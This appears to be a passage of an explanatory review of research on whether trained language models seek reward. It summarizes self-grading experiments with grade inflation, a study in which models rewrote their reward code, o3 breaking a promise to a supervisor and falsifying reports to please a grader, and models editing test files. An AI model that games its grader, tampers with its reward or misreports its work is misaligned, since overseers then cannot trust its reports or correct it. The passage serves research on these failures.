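Growth is highest when f is 0.8. Over ten rounds, two of which favor privacy, a group with f = 0.8 grows to 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 7 times its original size, while a group with f = 0.9 grows to about 4.4 times. The surviving disposition matches how often users reward each action, although no copy is trying to match anything. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the task was finished would favor f = 1. The model is of selection among copies in use, which works differently from the updates within a training run, but in both cases whoever supplies the reward helps determine which trade-offs the agents make.

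Turner qualified his argument in 2025, acknowledging that he hadn't understood how pretraining might let a language model think about reward from the start. A model that has read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning doesn't have to discover them by accident, so reward could strengthen thoughts about them early on. He thinks experiments are needed to determine the outcome.

### Models that grade themselves

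*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model controls its own reward. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in a sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and used 100 examples. The researchers compared three arrangements:

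| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What it receives as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from giving the model control of the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's rewards for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20.

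The external score for summaries measured how closely they matched the words of a reference summary. A good summary can use different words, so some of the 0.55 may reflect a strict score rather than overconfidence. A strict score doesn't explain the additional inflation in the Selfgrade condition.

Africa and Ting prove that an agent choosing actions to maximize its reward would always give itself the top grade in this situation. The results fit both that prediction and Turner's account. Suppose a model gives itself grades of 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, for an average reward of 0.75. Training makes the 0.9s more likely because they are above average, and the 0.6s less likely. The model could end up always giving high grades without representing reward. Because the quality of the summary doesn't affect the reward, nothing in training prevents it from getting worse. Quality doesn't have to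 fall, though, since Mistral still scored about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

The experiment therefore shows what reward can train into a model, but it doesn't distinguish a desire for reward from a habit of writing high numbers. It also can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting a grader's approval, because the model was its own grader. One way to test for a habit would be to tell the trained model that low grades now bring reward and see whether its grades change.

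Earlier, in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues had tested whether a habit of gaming rewards would spread. They trained models on a series of tasks that invited increasingly sophisticated gaming, starting with flattery. In less than 1 percent of trials, the models then rewrote the code that computed their reward, without having been trained to do so. This was early evidence for the third reading's central claim that reward shapes general dispositions. It did not show whether the models were pursuing reward itself or had learned to edit anything that kept them from succeeding.

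Useful dispositions can also spread beyond the situations in which they were rewarded. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations in fields such as health, education and law, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On most of more than 50 separate benchmarks, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing power but without these conversations. The reward appears to have changed the model's behavior in general, though a model that had only learned to expect graders to reward honesty could have earned the same scores.

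### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two possibilities by changing what a model believes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards affect its behavior. A model that earns high rewards without representing its grader doesn't count, so the definition allows for the kind of agent Turner describes.

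Simply telling a model the grader's preferences doesn't work well. In one trial, GPT-5.5 was told of a conflict between the grader and the user, but treated it as a test and followed the user. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that stated the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no such behavior to imitate.

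Changing beliefs about the grader alone also gave misleading results. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like it too, and write it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

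rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive result means the model favors the grader. The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. However, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favored the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well of the three.

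The main experiment followed OpenAI's o3 through a capabilities training run with no safety training. At each of four points in the run, the researchers made 36 versions of the model, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over each of the others. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

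The researchers then tested a more important choice than the use of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. Some versions of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
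|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. It would therefore have scored higher on an honesty test run under those conditions, even though its honesty depended more on the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

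Højmark and colleagues also examined models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing software tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

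These results are evidence against the strongest version of Turner's view, that we shouldn't expect reward-seeking without a special explanation. They are also the best evidence so far that language models can treat what a grader wants as a reason to act. They don't fully revive the signal reading, because the documents described what a grader approves of, not a number the model receives. A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that seeks a high reward would behave the same way in any task where approval determines the reward. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case where the grader would reject the work but a recording error would still produce a high reward.

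The experiment separates the grader's approval from that of users and developers, but it can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

The evidence of an upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, says the models in the study were almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, whereas newer models presumably are. Training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways, and the models didn't always recall the documents while working on the tasks. If the documents made one authority more convincing than another, that would distort the comparison at any one point in training, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

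Other evidence comes from models that hadn't read the invented documents. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 model chose to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to reveal such behavior, o3 models took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This result bears most directly on Turner's question because it suggests that thinking about the grader was helping the model earn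 reward.

### Why training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a recent paper, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The robot example shows how this could happen. If the robot only bins cans, its habit specific to cans gains 0.18 per update and its habit of predicting reward gains 0.03. If its training instead covers ten equally common kinds of task, each with its own specific habit, the habit for cans gains strength in only one update out of ten, for an average of 0.018 per update. Predicting reward helps with every task, so that habit still gains 0.03 per update and grows faster than the habit for cans.

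With these starting probabilities, predicting reward has the advantage once there are more than six kinds of task. If it started at a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would need more than 60 kinds. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts rare. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Variety therefore favors general strategies, not only reward-seeking.

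Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during training. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the pressures behind these changes, which the researchers checked against several training methods. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so developers can address the root cause. The framework describes how traits spread, so it supports reading reward as reinforcement. It doesn't show what a model with a given trait ultimately wants, or distinguish wanting reward from wanting approval.

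The result of training also depends on the motives a model starts with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the more common of two equally rewarded motives gains more. The same effect appears in the robot's table. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that reward can evaluate only the motives a model tries. Developers could therefore influence a model's motives before reinforcement learning begins, without changing the reward function.

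Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would lead a model to do well in training, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others. Good motives can do nearly as well if developers stop penalizing them. In one technique, inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed. The shortcut earns the same reward as it would without the instruction, but taking it no longer means disobeying. Højmark and colleagues say this can partly reduce the problem, though models may still generalize badly.
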